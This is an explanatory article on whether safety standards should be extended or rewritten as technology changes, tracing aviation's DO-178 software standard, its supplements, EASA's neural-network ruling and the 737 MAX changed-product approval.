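# Whether AI safety standards should be extended piecemeal or rewritten as technology changes

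## What does it mean to extend a safety standard or to rewrite it?

A safety standard is a document that sets out what developers must do or show before others accept their product as safe enough to use. Committees of engineers write most standards around the technology they know, and eventually someone builds a product the committee did not have in mind. The two broad responses are to extend the standard, which means changing what it covers while keeping its core text and assumptions, or to rewrite it, which means replacing its core structure or assumptions.

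In 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, considered proposals to build a neural network into an aircraft system. Neural networks get their behaviour from training on data, while aviation's software standard, DO-178C, assumes that programmers turn written requirements into code. EASA also found that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover whether people can understand an AI system's output or how to assess the system ethically. EASA's three-page ruling, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), left those specifications unchanged and required the applicant to meet additional objectives from a concept paper the agency had published four months earlier. The ruling kept DO-178C on its list of reference documents.

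### The layers of rules

Aviation rules come in layers with different authors and different legal force, so how hard a rule is to change depends on its layer. *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024), which EASA wrote with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry, describes both agencies' rule-making systems.

| Layer | European Union | United States | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
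| Statute | Basic Regulation (Parliament and Council) | Acts of Congress | Yes |
| Regulation | Implementing rules (Commission) | Title 14, Code of Federal Regulations (FAA) | Yes |
| Technical specification | Certification specifications (EASA) | Airworthiness parts of Title 14 (FAA) | EU: only once part of the agreed basis for certifying a product. US: yes |
| Accepted means of compliance | Acceptable means of compliance (EASA) | Advisory circulars (FAA) | No |
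| Industry standard | EUROCAE, SAE and other bodies | RTCA, SAE and other bodies | No |
| Guidance | Guidance material, certification memoranda (EASA) | Policy statements (FAA) | No |

Aircraft software is an example of how the layers connect. A binding US regulation, 25.1309, governs the safety of systems on large aeroplanes, and EASA has a specification with the same number. Neither covers how to write code, so each agency publishes a document naming DO-178C as an accepted means of compliance, which is a method for showing that a legal requirement is met. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C.

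DO-178C is formally optional. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European document that points to it, describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance, and an applicant may propose another if it gives equivalent safety and EASA approves it for that product. But Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, called compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, the primary route to approval for about two decades. Engineers can come to follow a non-binding standard in their daily practice, so a committee that changes the standard can change that practice without new legislation.

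### Objectives, levels and safety cases

An objective is a result that the developer must show, for example that the source code does what the detailed requirements specify. An activity is a way of showing it. For example, an engineer reviews the code against those requirements, and the record of the review becomes evidence. A committee can extend a standard to a new programming technique by offering a new activity without changing the objective. If no activity can meet the objective, the standard needs a deeper change.

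The number of objectives that apply depends on the software's assurance level, a grade from A to E based on how bad a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but the number that need independent checking rises from 21 to 33.

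Standards also differ in how much freedom they leave. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a cliff, where a prescriptive rule requires the owner to put up a rail one metre high, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over the edge, by whatever method works. The paper, written by two people from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and two from the safety consultancy Adelard, prefers goal-based rules. It argues that prescriptive rules record the best practice of the time they were written, and may end up barring developers from better practice. They also put responsibility in the wrong place, because an owner who has installed the rail has done what the law requires, and if somebody falls anyway, people blame the rule.

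Goal-based standards also create work, much of it for the regulator. Someone has to decide whether a particular fence or net is good enough, and whether evidence from one industry's standard is worth as much as evidence from another's. The two labels are also less distinct than the cliff example suggests. The National Academies in the United States warn that people use "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently, and the British review *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that pure versions of either are rare. DO-178C, for example, mixes the two. It leaves methods open, but its objectives concern the development process, such as reviews and test coverage, rather than the safety of the aircraft directly, so it may look goal-based to a programmer and prescriptive to an aircraft designer.

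Under a goal-based rule, the developer usually makes the case for approval in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer of air traffic software might claim that all the evidence comes from the version controllers will use, and support that claim with build records. Penny and colleagues distinguished direct evidence, such as test results, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence deserves trust. They also held that testing is convincing only for average times between failures below about 100,000 hours. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, which is 10,000 times longer. That gap explains much of why software standards focus so heavily on how developers build the product, and why a new way of building it causes so much trouble.

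### From one ruling to a replacement

**A ruling for one project** is the shallowest change. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *What is a special condition?* (2024), defines a special condition as a regulation for a particular aircraft design. The FAA may issue one when a novel or unusual design feature leaves the existing rules inadequate. The European rule, which Britain has kept in UK CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*, also allows one when the product will be used in an unconventional way, or when experience or newly identified hazards point to unsafe conditions. By contrast, the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) bars staff from using special conditions to upgrade a standard where nothing about the design is novel, so a US rule that has proved too weak must be fixed another way.

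FAA staff draft the wording of a special condition in an issue paper, a structured record of how the agency and the applicant settle a disputed point. EASA's equivalent is the certification review item. The FAA introduced issue papers because its staff had been handling such points by conversation and letter, and many were found unresolved late in a project. Once the paper is closed, the responsible FAA office publishes the special condition as a proposed rule. The rest of the regulations stay the same, and the condition may match their intended level of safety but not raise it. EASA's neural-network ruling came just under a year after the agency opened its draft objectives for comment in April 2021.

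Under its own order, the FAA treats issuing the same paper on project after project as a sign that the policy is mature enough for general guidance. For small jets, the agency went further and proposed in *Certification of Turbojets* (2009) to amend the regulations themselves, in part to end the workload of processing special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety one aircraft at a time.

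**Interpretive guidance** applies to everyone but leaves the rule's text and requirements unchanged. The regulator issues it alone, as a certification memorandum in Europe or a policy statement in the United States. Neither agency sets a standard timeline, but because no committee has to agree on a new standard, the process could plausibly take months, while deeper changes take years.

**A supplement** is a companion document that adds, modifies or deletes objectives when a developer uses a given technique. DO-178C has three, for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about software). They were published with DO-178C in December 2011, seven years after RTCA and EUROCAE approved the work. The standards committee writes the supplements and the regulator recognises them. The core document remains in force, and EASA tells applicants not to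 use a supplement on its own. A profile similarly adapts a general framework to one sector or technology.

**A separate added layer** goes between existing documents and leaves them in force. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have had a joint committee on AI since 2019, which is drafting a machine-learning standard to fit between the standard for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still listed the standard as under development. EASA is also adding a layer, in regulation, and published a first proposal in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency had yet to issue its responses to comments on that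 proposal, and that a second proposal, for individual parts of aviation, would follow. By then, EASA's ruling for applicants with a neural network was more than four years old.

A new edition lets the committee reopen any sentence, but in practice approvals given under the old edition stand. DO-178C took seven years to write, and EASA took another 21 months to issue a means of compliance that recognised it. A company with DO-178B processes may still use them for new software if the processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and have not changed significantly. Extra conditions apply to newer programming techniques, and the company may not claim that the result satisfies DO-178C.

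**A replacement** changes the core structure. The regulator or legislature decides whether to replace a regulation, while a committee and then the regulator decide for an industry standard. The new text usually aims at the same level of safety as the old one. EASA rewrote its small-aeroplane specifications this way in 2017, turning detailed design rules into goals. Five years later, the rewritten code still needed a special condition for neural networks, despite its goal-based wording. The gap that EASA named was confined to explainability and ethics, so the rewrite had not failed.

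A regulator can also replace a standard by accepting another industry's standard as a substitute. A joint EASA and FAA task force used DO-178C and its hardware counterpart to derive twenty criteria for judging substitutes, and tried them on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. It proposed starting with pilot projects that have their own issue papers, then writing a generic paper, and finally establishing a new means of compliance. Work began in June 2019. By January 2024, the task force had run a trial and proposed this procedure, but no substitute had been recognised.

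### When text and assumptions part ways

These steps range from extending a standard to rewriting it, but the amount of new text is a poor guide to where a change falls in that range. DO-178C was a new edition of the whole document, yet it is closer to an extension, because its committee intended not to make the standard more demanding and still treated software as code that people derive from requirements. EASA's three-page ruling altered no existing specification, but it introduced objectives for learning assurance, which are planned actions to show that errors in training a model have been found and corrected. This is closer to a rewrite because, for that project at least, it dropped the assumption that software's behaviour comes from what programmers write.

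Political scientists have names for these patterns. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, take up four that Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen had set out in 2005:

- Displacement: new rules take the place of old ones, sometimes slowly, as people defect to a rival system.
- Layering: new rules go on top of old ones or beside them.
- Drift: the rules stay the same while their effect changes, because the world around them has changed and nobody responds.
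- Conversion: the words stay the same and people deliberately apply them in a new way.

Adding supplements or layers to a standard is layering, and reading it expansively in a guidance memo can be conversion. Drift, in which a rule becomes weaker even though the regulator leaves it unchanged, is easy to miss. For example, a rule may require structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program's code its tests have exercised. In hand-written software, this measure exposes untested branches. In a typical neural network, almost every input runs the same code, so a handful of tests can reach full coverage and reveal very little.

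Layering can also produce large changes. Mahoney and Thelen point to Britain's House of Lords, which governments reformed piece by piece over the twentieth century without abolishing it, and which ended up defending civil liberties instead of aristocratic interests. Where opponents can block change, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering if the rules leave little room for interpretation and drift if the rules are loose. Displacement is more likely where the old system has weak defenders. Aviation software looks like a case for layering because the committees work by consensus, companies have large investments in approved processes, and the objectives are fairly tight. This is an inference from the theory, though, and Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, objected that work on drift, conversion and layering had not produced clear empirical indicators for telling when each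 is under way.

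## How did aviation fit new programming methods into its software standard?

Aviation rewrote its software standard twice in the first eleven years and has extended it since. RTCA published the original DO-178 in January 1982, two years after it and EUROCAE had each set up a software committee. *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (Elliott, 2011), a Boeing engineer's account of the standard's history, describes that edition as a set of best practices. The edition sorted software into three tiers (critical, essential and non-essential) and required applicants to meet its intent, but it set no specific objectives. People in the industry quickly agreed that it needed revision, because it did not cover the software development process or make clear which documents the authorities needed to see.

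DO-178A followed in 1985 and was very different, with rigorous requirements for the development process and its records. Many companies were new to avionics software and did not understand how to satisfy the standard. Elliott reports that entire projects failed because applicants and authorities disagreed, and that authorities differed widely between regions.

A third committee started work in 1989 and replaced the structure again. DO-178B introduced the present assurance levels, a strong emphasis on tests derived from requirements, a tighter definition of the software process and more documentation. The old tiers do not correspond exactly to the new levels. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013), software approved as "essential" under DO-178A can qualify as level C or D, but normally not as A or B.

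| Edition | Published | Committee at work | Grades | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178 | January 1982 | 1980–1982 | Three tiers | First shared set of practices |
| DO-178A | March 1985 | 1983–1985 | Three tiers | Requirements for process and records |
| DO-178B | December 1992 | 1989–1992 | Levels A to E | New levels, requirements-based testing |
| DO-178C | December 2011 | 2005–2011 | Levels A to E | Corrections to the core, plus supplements |

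The edition that changed the core least took the longest to write.

### A mandate to keep the core

DO-178B was twelve years old when RTCA and EUROCAE approved work on its successor in December 2004. By then, avionics companies had adopted object-oriented languages and tools that generate code from diagrams, and regulators had dealt with the resulting questions in separate issue papers and position papers. The new joint committee was meant to combine these into one agreed document.

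*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) sets out the committee's instructions, which were to keep the objective-based approach, keep the objectives independent of any technology and stay backward compatible with DO-178B. Before adding guidance to the core, members had to ask whether a clarification in a supporting document would be enough. Changes had to meet a documented need, and anyone who wanted to alter the number of assurance levels had to justify it to the governing body. The sponsors wanted the changes made "without raising the bar" because they believed DO-178B had struck the right balance between the effort it demanded and the confidence it gave.

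One of the committee's first directives was to "strive to minimize changes to the existing text", including the objectives, activities, levels and document structure. After many procedural discussions, the committee reworded it to call for whatever changes were needed to address current practice and emerging trends, and "to allow change with technology". Pothon thought this closer to the original intent. The new wording gave members more room to make changes, but it began by requiring backward compatibility, so proposals that upset companies' existing processes were still hard to get accepted. *DO-178C* (Brosgol and Comar, 2010), a conference presentation by two engineers at the software tools company AdaCore, still listed the old wording among the terms of reference in April 2010.

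The mandate also required a written rationale for every DO-178B objective. The plan was to write this early. Members could then have checked proposed changes to the core text against an objective's purpose, which would have helped to settle arguments. The rationale came too late for that, and the committee published it in a supporting document, DO-248C.

The number of objectives gives a rough measure of how far the core moved. Brosgol and Comar counted 66 at level A in DO-178B, against the 71 that Rapita Systems counts in DO-178C. Pothon's list of changes accounts for all five additions:

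- Two cover parameter data items, which are configuration tables that a company can change separately from the program.
- Two come from spelling out the duties of quality assurance staff.
- One covers code that a compiler adds and that nobody can trace back to the source.

Pothon classes the last three as "hidden objectives" that DO-178B already contained but did not list in its tables, which leaves two that were new in substance. At level D the number of objectives fell from 28 to 26, mainly because developers no longer have to submit source code or detailed requirements as evidence. This change makes it easier to use off-the-shelf software. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, rates most of the revisions as moderate, meaning they call for some extra checks but leave the basic concepts unchanged.

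### How a supplement works

The committee put most of the new technical content into three supplements, each of which follows the section numbering of DO-178C. Where the core text still applies, the supplement marks the section as unchanged. Where a technique needs different guidance, the supplement replaces the core text. Any new subsections go at the end, with a prefix such as "MB" for model-based development. The supplements handle the tables of objectives in the same way.

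A developer who uses one of these techniques is expected to apply its supplement. At the start of a project, the developer lists the applicable supplements in the certification plan and explains which objectives cover which parts of the software. A developer who generates some code from models and proves properties of the rest may need two supplements, and must then also explain in the plan how they fit together.

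In **model-based development** (covered by DO-331, or ED-218 in Europe), engineers express requirements or designs in a precise, usually graphical, language from which tools can generate code. The core of DO-178 separates high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from, but a model can serve as either. DO-331 therefore distinguishes specification models from design models, and requires a set of requirements above each model so that reviewers have something independent to check it against.

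DO-331 also gives credit for simulating a model. The FAA added that a developer who replaces some reviews with simulation should show that the two together detect every error that reviews alone could detect. The same applies when simulation replaces some testing on the target computer.

**Object-oriented technology** (DO-332, or ED-217) was the hardest to get through the committee. In object-oriented programming, a programmer can define a general class of object and then specialised subclasses that inherit or override its behaviour. The program may not select which version to use until it runs, but under DO-178, developers are expected to establish beforehand what the program will do.

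Elliott gives an example of what can go wrong. A general speed controller has a function that adjusts the speed, and after any positive adjustment the speed cannot be zero. Another function relies on this when it divides distance by speed to get the travel time. A programmer then writes an automatic controller as a subclass. It sets speed in its own way, so the programmer leaves the old adjustment function empty. When code written for the general controller calls that function, nothing happens and the speed stays at zero. The travel-time calculation then divides by zero, even though each piece of code looks reasonable on its own.

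The supplement addresses this with a new objective, based on a principle that the computer scientist Barbara Liskov set out in 1987. Under that principle, anything provable about objects of a type should also hold for objects of its subtypes. In the draft that Brosgol and Comar describe, a developer could meet the objective in any of three ways: prove that each substitution is safe, run every subclass through all the tests of the classes it can replace, or, at each point where the program calls a function, test every version that could run there.

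The subgroup took years to write the supplement, DO-332. It first expected to correct and expand a best-practice handbook that NASA, Boeing and others had worked on from 2000 to 2005. Elliott recalls two years of discord and little progress before new members dropped the handbook and started again from the theory of types in programming languages. The committee approved the main text in October 2009, but some members were still attacking it a year later. DO-332 also changed the boundary between code and data. Some programs run on a virtual machine, which is software that reads a file and carries out the instructions in it. The supplement requires developers to verify such a file as code, even though the underlying computer handles it as data.

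**Formal methods** (DO-333, or ED-216) already had a place in DO-178B as an alternative, but AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* explains that there was no common understanding of how they fitted in with the other objectives. DO-333 supplies one, and allows proof to replace certain kinds of testing. (Readers who look up the European texts should know that Pothon's paper swaps the numbers ED-216 and ED-218. EASA and RTCA both give ED-216 for formal methods.)

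### Replacing a test with a proof

An invented example of a low-level requirement is that a flight control routine must pass on any commanded rudder angle between −25 and +25 degrees and replace any angle outside that range with the nearer limit. The objective is that the compiled program complies with this requirement.

Under the core text, an engineer derives tests from the requirement. These tests might include an ordinary angle, both limits and several angles beyond them. The team runs the tests, explains any discrepancies and then measures structural coverage. At level A, the tests have to show that each condition in every decision in the program can change that decision's outcome on its own.

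Under DO-333, the team can write the requirement as a formula that relates output to input, then use a proof tool to check the source code against the formula for every possible angle. A successful proof can replace tests against that requirement. The team must also show that the formula correctly expresses the requirement, because otherwise the proof isn't evidence that the code does what was required. The method must also be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A sound tool may still raise false alarms, which the committee treated as a matter of convenience.

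The proof covers the source code, but the aircraft runs object code compiled from it. The team therefore needs a further analysis to show that the property still holds in the object code. The team must also still do some testing on the target computer, because the proof does not cover the hardware.

Finally, the team has to justify its trust in the proof tool, and how much justification it needs depends on what the proof replaces. According to Brosgol and Comar, the lowest of five qualification levels is enough if the proof only replaces a check of the source code. But if the team also relies on the proof to reduce robustness tests, which feed the program abnormal inputs, software at level A or B needs a tool qualified one level higher. At that higher level, someone must document everything the tool does, describe its architecture and verify it against its requirements.

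These qualification rules are in DO-330 (ED-215), which the committee at one point called a supplement too. It became a separate document for two reasons. First, a supplement amends the core document, whereas DO-330 has a complete set of objectives of its own. DO-178B had applied the rules for airborne software to the tools that generate it, and some of those rules made little sense for tools, since a memory overflow in a tool on an office computer does not have the consequences of one in flight. Second, the committee wanted tool vendors to be able to qualify a product once for several industries, such as space, cars and medical devices. Each industry's own standard specifies when a tool needs qualifying and to what level, and DO-330 sets out the work required.

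### The rewrites that the committee turned down

Some members wanted a different kind of standard. In April 2005, C. Michael Holloway of NASA wrote to the committee's email forum that standards outside the United States were moving towards goals and safety arguments. Holloway considered DO-178B mostly prescriptive, an approach he found "increasingly difficult to justify on technical grounds", and expected that the directive to minimise changes would keep it that way. That August, Martyn Thomas of the British software company Praxis agreed, arguing that the link between how a system is developed and how it behaves is too weak for a prescribed process to justify confidence. Thomas thought certification should instead depend on a mathematically sound argument about the delivered system.

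Brosgol and Comar describe the choice as one between "major surgery" and "minor surgery". Major surgery would have left only goals in the core and moved the requirements for particular approaches into supplements. Taken to its conclusion, this would have moved testing out of the core too, since it is one approach among several. Elliott lists a related complaint about DO-178B, that some of its objectives, such as the strict coverage measure at level A, are themselves methods, so a developer has no real alternative way to meet them. Minor surgery kept testing in the core as the normal route and let supplements replace parts of it.

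The committee chose to make small changes to DO-178B rather than replace it with a goal-based standard, and Brosgol and Comar give its reasons. DO-178B had worked well. As of 2010, no software certified to level A had caused a death in commercial aviation. Experience with goal-based standards had been mixed, and adopting one would have required both developers and regulators to change how they thought. Safety cases also tended to consider hazards one at a time, while most accidents come from a combination of factors.

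The safety record is the most persuasive of these, but it reflects the whole approval system. The FAA acknowledged in 2013 that DO-178B was ambiguous in places and did not adequately address some areas, and that it had used issue papers on individual projects to make up for this. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the regulators. The objection about combined hazards is weaker, since DO-178 does not cover hazard analysis either, which is left to a separate safety process. A later report for the FAA reconstructed the safety argument implicit in DO-178C. It found that the reasoning from evidence to conclusions was hard to discern, and that an alternative built on an explicit case "seems feasible".

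Gérard Ladier of Airbus, who became the committee's European co-chair, had also defended judging the process on principle. He argued in 2003 that nobody can guarantee dependability by assessing finished software, so assurance has to come from how people develop it. Thomas claimed nearly the opposite, and the committee had no data that could settle the matter. It had about 110 regular participants and a voting rule close to unanimity, which favoured keeping the existing text. In *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee*, Daniels (2011), a committee member, asks whether safety standards are better written by large groups that consider every point of view or by small ones that keep a document coherent.

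Another proposal, Information Paper 217 (IP217), came from the subgroup on issues and rationale. It would have replaced the fixed pair of high-level and low-level requirements with one process, repeated over as many tiers of requirements as a system needed. Jaffe, Busser and colleagues (2008), in *Progress Report on Some Proposed Upgrades*, argued that separate guidance for each technique would not be enough to keep the techniques consistent with one another, and that some of the core vocabulary needed modernising first. DO-331's difficulty in placing models between the two levels supports their argument. But the objectives for levels A to C use the term "low-level requirements" throughout, and companies had organised their plans and records around it. Changing it would have been hard to reconcile with backward compatibility, and DO-178C kept the two levels.

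The committee sometimes wanted more change than it was allowed to make. Its full meeting voted repeatedly to merge DO-178 with DO-278, the equivalent standard for ground systems such as air traffic control, but RTCA's management committee overruled it. Ferrell (2008), in *Perspectives*, reported that the FAA's representatives on the management committee expected the two sets of objectives to differ, because ground suppliers were less mature and might not meet the stricter airborne ones. Ferrell, a consultant who had helped to draft the committee's mandate, replied that less mature suppliers need stricter rules. According to Pothon, the merger was also refused because some companies feared side effects on projects already under way with DO-278.

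By then Ferrell had also lost faith in the overall plan and wrote that the drafters had "naively" thought a minimal update and a few supplements would be enough. The plan did not save time. Aviation Today's *DO-178C* (2012) reported that the package was 700 pages long and three years late. It also reported complaints that software tool vendors had too much influence, especially over the model-based supplement, because the FAA lacked its own coding experts. The FAA took 19 months to recognise DO-178C and its supplements, although it had recognised DO-178B within six weeks of publication.

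### Adding to the core since 2011

The committee hoped that others could later write new supplements without changing the core. Its successor is now trying this with off-the-shelf and open-source software. Minutes from RTCA (2021) record the decision to use the supplement format, with drafters allowed to refer to the core documents but not revise them. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) likewise state that the new documents should not require changes to the existing ones. They divide the work into two parts, with levels C and D first and the more demanding levels A and B due in 2027. The responsible subgroup's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2*, still lists the first part as a draft, with a target date of June 2026.

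The older companion documents are also due for revision. EUROCAE's *WG-117* page lists new editions of the tool qualification document and the supporting information for 2029, and of the model-based supplement for 2030, but no new edition of the core document.

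## What gaps did aviation's supplements leave?

DO-178C kept most of the existing core standard and put new techniques into supplements. Some of the gaps it left come from extending the standard, because people who cannot reopen a core text have to correct it elsewhere. Others would probably have appeared in a rewritten standard too.

### Corrections outside the core text

Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. Under DO-178B, developers at that level had to produce detailed requirements and source code, but almost no objective required anyone to check them. According to Pothon, the DO-178C committee stopped asking for the requirements and code as evidence because of this inconsistency.

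The change introduced another inconsistency. Level D developers must still archive whatever they would need to regenerate the software, which is difficult without source code. They must also document the design of their partitions to show that one program cannot corrupt another. The committee had already approved the core text when it discussed the problem, so it added a frequently asked question, FAQ 84, to the companion document DO-248C. According to FAQ 84, detailed requirements and source code may still have to exist, but developers need not submit them as evidence. Pothon expected that more clarification would be needed.

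DO-248C has a lower status than the text it corrects because it is only supporting information, which nobody has to comply with. European certification authorities still used it to discourage practices that the core allows. For example, the core lets developers write one level of requirements instead of two. FAQ 81, which the authorities initiated, recommends against this because it can leave gaps between what the system needs and what programmers build. FAQ 82 discourages writing most of the detailed requirements in pseudocode, an informal notation that resembles a program, because tests based on it are less likely to reveal wrong or missing functions. Both recommendations seem sensible, but an engineer who reads only the core may not learn of them until an assessor objects.

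Some defects are ordinary drafting errors. DO-178C uses "compiling, linking and loading data" sometimes for the instructions given to the tools that turn source code into a running program, and sometimes for what those tools produce. One section lists this data as both an input and an output of the same process. Pothon considers the text understandable but advises companies to distinguish instructions from results in their own plans. Holloway found that two tables give different rules for how strictly a level C developer must control changes to the records that link requirements, code and tests. The simple solution is to apply the stricter rule.

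Any long standard has errors like these, and a rewritten one might have more because all of its text is new. Extending a standard mainly affects how long its errors last. No new edition of the core is planned, so the errors from 2011 are likely to remain into the 2030s.

### Techniques that overlap and hardware that fits nowhere

Each supplement amends the core separately, so a developer who uses two of them has to work out how the amendments combine. Holloway and a NASA colleague, Patrick Graydon, tried this for one small part of the standard, the level D argument that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect what the system needs. The supplements on formal methods and object-oriented technology were easy to combine because they add different material to that argument. The model-based supplement was harder to combine with either. It offers two ways to show that requirements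 are accurate and consistent, and a developer who chooses simulation must also show that the simulation's cases, procedures and results are correct.

This gap comes from extending the standard through supplements, and it grows as more are added. Three supplements allow four combinations of two or more, while five would allow 26. Most projects will need only one or two of these combinations. Some committee members had wanted a rewritten core with a shared vocabulary for models and requirements, which might have avoided much of the work of fitting the supplements together.

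Multicore processors did not fit into any supplement. These chips contain several processing cores, which usually share memory and the connections to it. A program on one core can therefore slow down a program on another, even if the two exchange no data. Suppose a flight control routine has a deadline of 10 milliseconds. It always finishes within 8 milliseconds when it runs alone, but needs 12 when a neighbouring core is busy. Engineers who test each program separately will miss the fault.

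The core standard was already weak on timing. DO-178B had assumed that reviewers could check a program's longest possible running time in the source code. Pothon thought this had been acceptable when programmers mostly used assembly language, which is close to the processor's own instructions, but was no longer realistic. The committee expanded an FAQ with a list of difficulties, but Pothon thought the list added no real information. Multicore chips made the problem worse because timing on them depends on both the software and the chip's design, which were covered by separate documents.

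Regulators dealt with multicore chips themselves. The Certification Authorities Software Team, an international group of regulators' software specialists, published a position paper called CAST-32A in 2016. The team asked developers to identify how cores can interfere with each other, to control the chip's settings, and to verify that all the programs work correctly and on time when they run together. The paper was not official policy, so authorities applied it one project at a time. EASA turned it into a formal means of compliance, AMC 20-193, in 2022. The FAA issued matching guidance in 2024, 13 years after RTCA published DO-178C.

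A new supplement would probably not have been faster. The three from 2011 appear to be the only technology supplements so far, and another, on off-the-shelf and open-source software, was still a draft in 2026. A rewrite in 2011 would have helped only if its writers had foreseen the problem or set a goal broad enough to cover it, such as showing that every program meets its deadlines on the actual hardware. Even then, regulators would have had to explain what evidence was good enough for a multicore chip, which is most of what CAST-32A did.

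### Objectives without reasons

The written rationale for DO-178C's objectives came late and left out many of the reasons. Explicate '78, a project that NASA and the FAA agreed on in 2012, shows how much was missing. Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument that DO-178C implies but never states. Such an argument needs a conclusion, premises that support it, and a warrant, which explains why those premises are enough. They kept as close as possible to the standard's wording, did not guess at missing reasons, and finished the reconstruction before judging it. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed the drafts.

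At level D, the conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It depends on two premises:

- The high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements.
- The compiled program satisfies the high-level requirements.

At level D, developers establish the premise about requirements by showing that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, can be traced to them, and are accurate and consistent. At level C, they must also show that the requirements are verifiable, that they follow the company's own standards and that their algorithms are accurate. Neither DO-178C nor DO-248C explains why meeting these objectives is enough at either level, so Holloway and Graydon had to write warrants that merely asserted that it was. They also found no definition of "accurate", so developers and assessors have to agree on one themselves.

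The committee's discussions help explain the omission. According to Holloway, members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but they agreed little on the specific reasons, and even less on why an objective should apply at one level and not another. Holloway suggests this may be one reason applicants often complain that different assessors ask for different things. An assessor who doesn't know what an objective is for has little basis for deciding whether unusual evidence satisfies it.

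DO-178B was a complete rewrite and also lacked an agreed rationale, so extension did not cause this gap. But extension made the missing rationale a bigger problem, because anyone who wants to replace a test with a proof has to know what the test was meant to achieve. Researchers at the University of York and the defence company QinetiQ studied this question for some of the testing objectives, and the subgroup that wrote the formal methods supplement considered their unpublished results.

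Leaving the reasons out also has an advantage, because people who disagree about why a practice works can still agree to require it. A consensus standard may depend on such agreement. Holloway believed that if the project had guessed at the missing reasons, every reader would have found something to dispute, and the work would almost certainly have collapsed after its first outside review. A committee that rewrote DO-178C from first principles would have faced the same disputes and might never have finished.

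Holloway had argued in 2005 for a standard built on goals and safety arguments, so he was not a neutral observer. Readers can easily check his finding that reasons are missing against the text, so it doesn't depend much on his views. His suggestion that an approach based on explicit arguments would be feasible is more speculative, because nobody had yet built and tested one as a replacement for DO-178C.

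### Correct software, wrong requirements

DO-178C is about whether software meets its requirements. A separate system safety process is mostly responsible for checking that the requirements are the right ones, and it also sets the software's assurance level. If that process misses a hazard, the developer may implement a dangerous requirement perfectly. If it sets the level too low, the developer will do too little checking for the severity of the hazard.

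The two processes do exchange information. When software engineers add a requirement beyond what the system engineers asked for, they must explain why it exists and send it to the safety assessors. This works for requirements that somebody has written down, but no objective directly requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete, even though DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities its documents should have.

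Safety can also depend on design choices that no software test would flag. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, describe a designer who saves money by putting a function in an unrelated unit that has spare processing power. The code may be correct, but when the unit fails, the crew may struggle to connect the error messages with what the aircraft is doing. Aviation's software rules are most detailed about implementing requirements, but the paper cites some evidence that defects in the requirements themselves are a bigger problem.

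Standards bodies made this division so that programmers would not have to be safety experts and each group of specialists could maintain its own document. The documents also appeared at different times. No standard for developing whole aircraft systems existed when the DO-178B committee was working. SAE published one, ARP4754, in 1996, and the DO-178C committee later revised its own introductory chapter to match the 2010 edition.

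A rewrite that covered only software would have left the same gap. Closing it would require merging the software and system standards or writing a requirement that covers both. Holloway questioned whether the software and system processes can stay separate as designers give software more functions and connect it more closely to the rest of the aircraft.

### The 737 MAX and the changed-product rule

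The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of carrying forward an old approval. The case concerns the approval of an aircraft rather than the text of DO-178C, but both raise the question of how far people can build on an earlier judgement before they have to make a new one.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737-8 MAX by amending the existing type certificate, which is the regulator's approval of an aircraft design. Under the changed-product rule, parts of the design that are changed or affected by a change must generally meet the latest regulations. The older regulations can still apply to unaffected parts, to changes that are not significant, and where meeting the newer rule would be impractical or would add little safety.

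The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led to MCAS, a new software function that was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s and could push the nose down automatically. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected a single faulty sensor had triggered MCAS in both MAX crashes by wrongly indicating that the aircraft was about to stall. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA's own review of the aircraft after the crashes (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as its first safety issue, followed by MCAS's ability to reset and repeat its command.

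The FAA asked a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. It also concluded that the rule worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or how pilots would respond.

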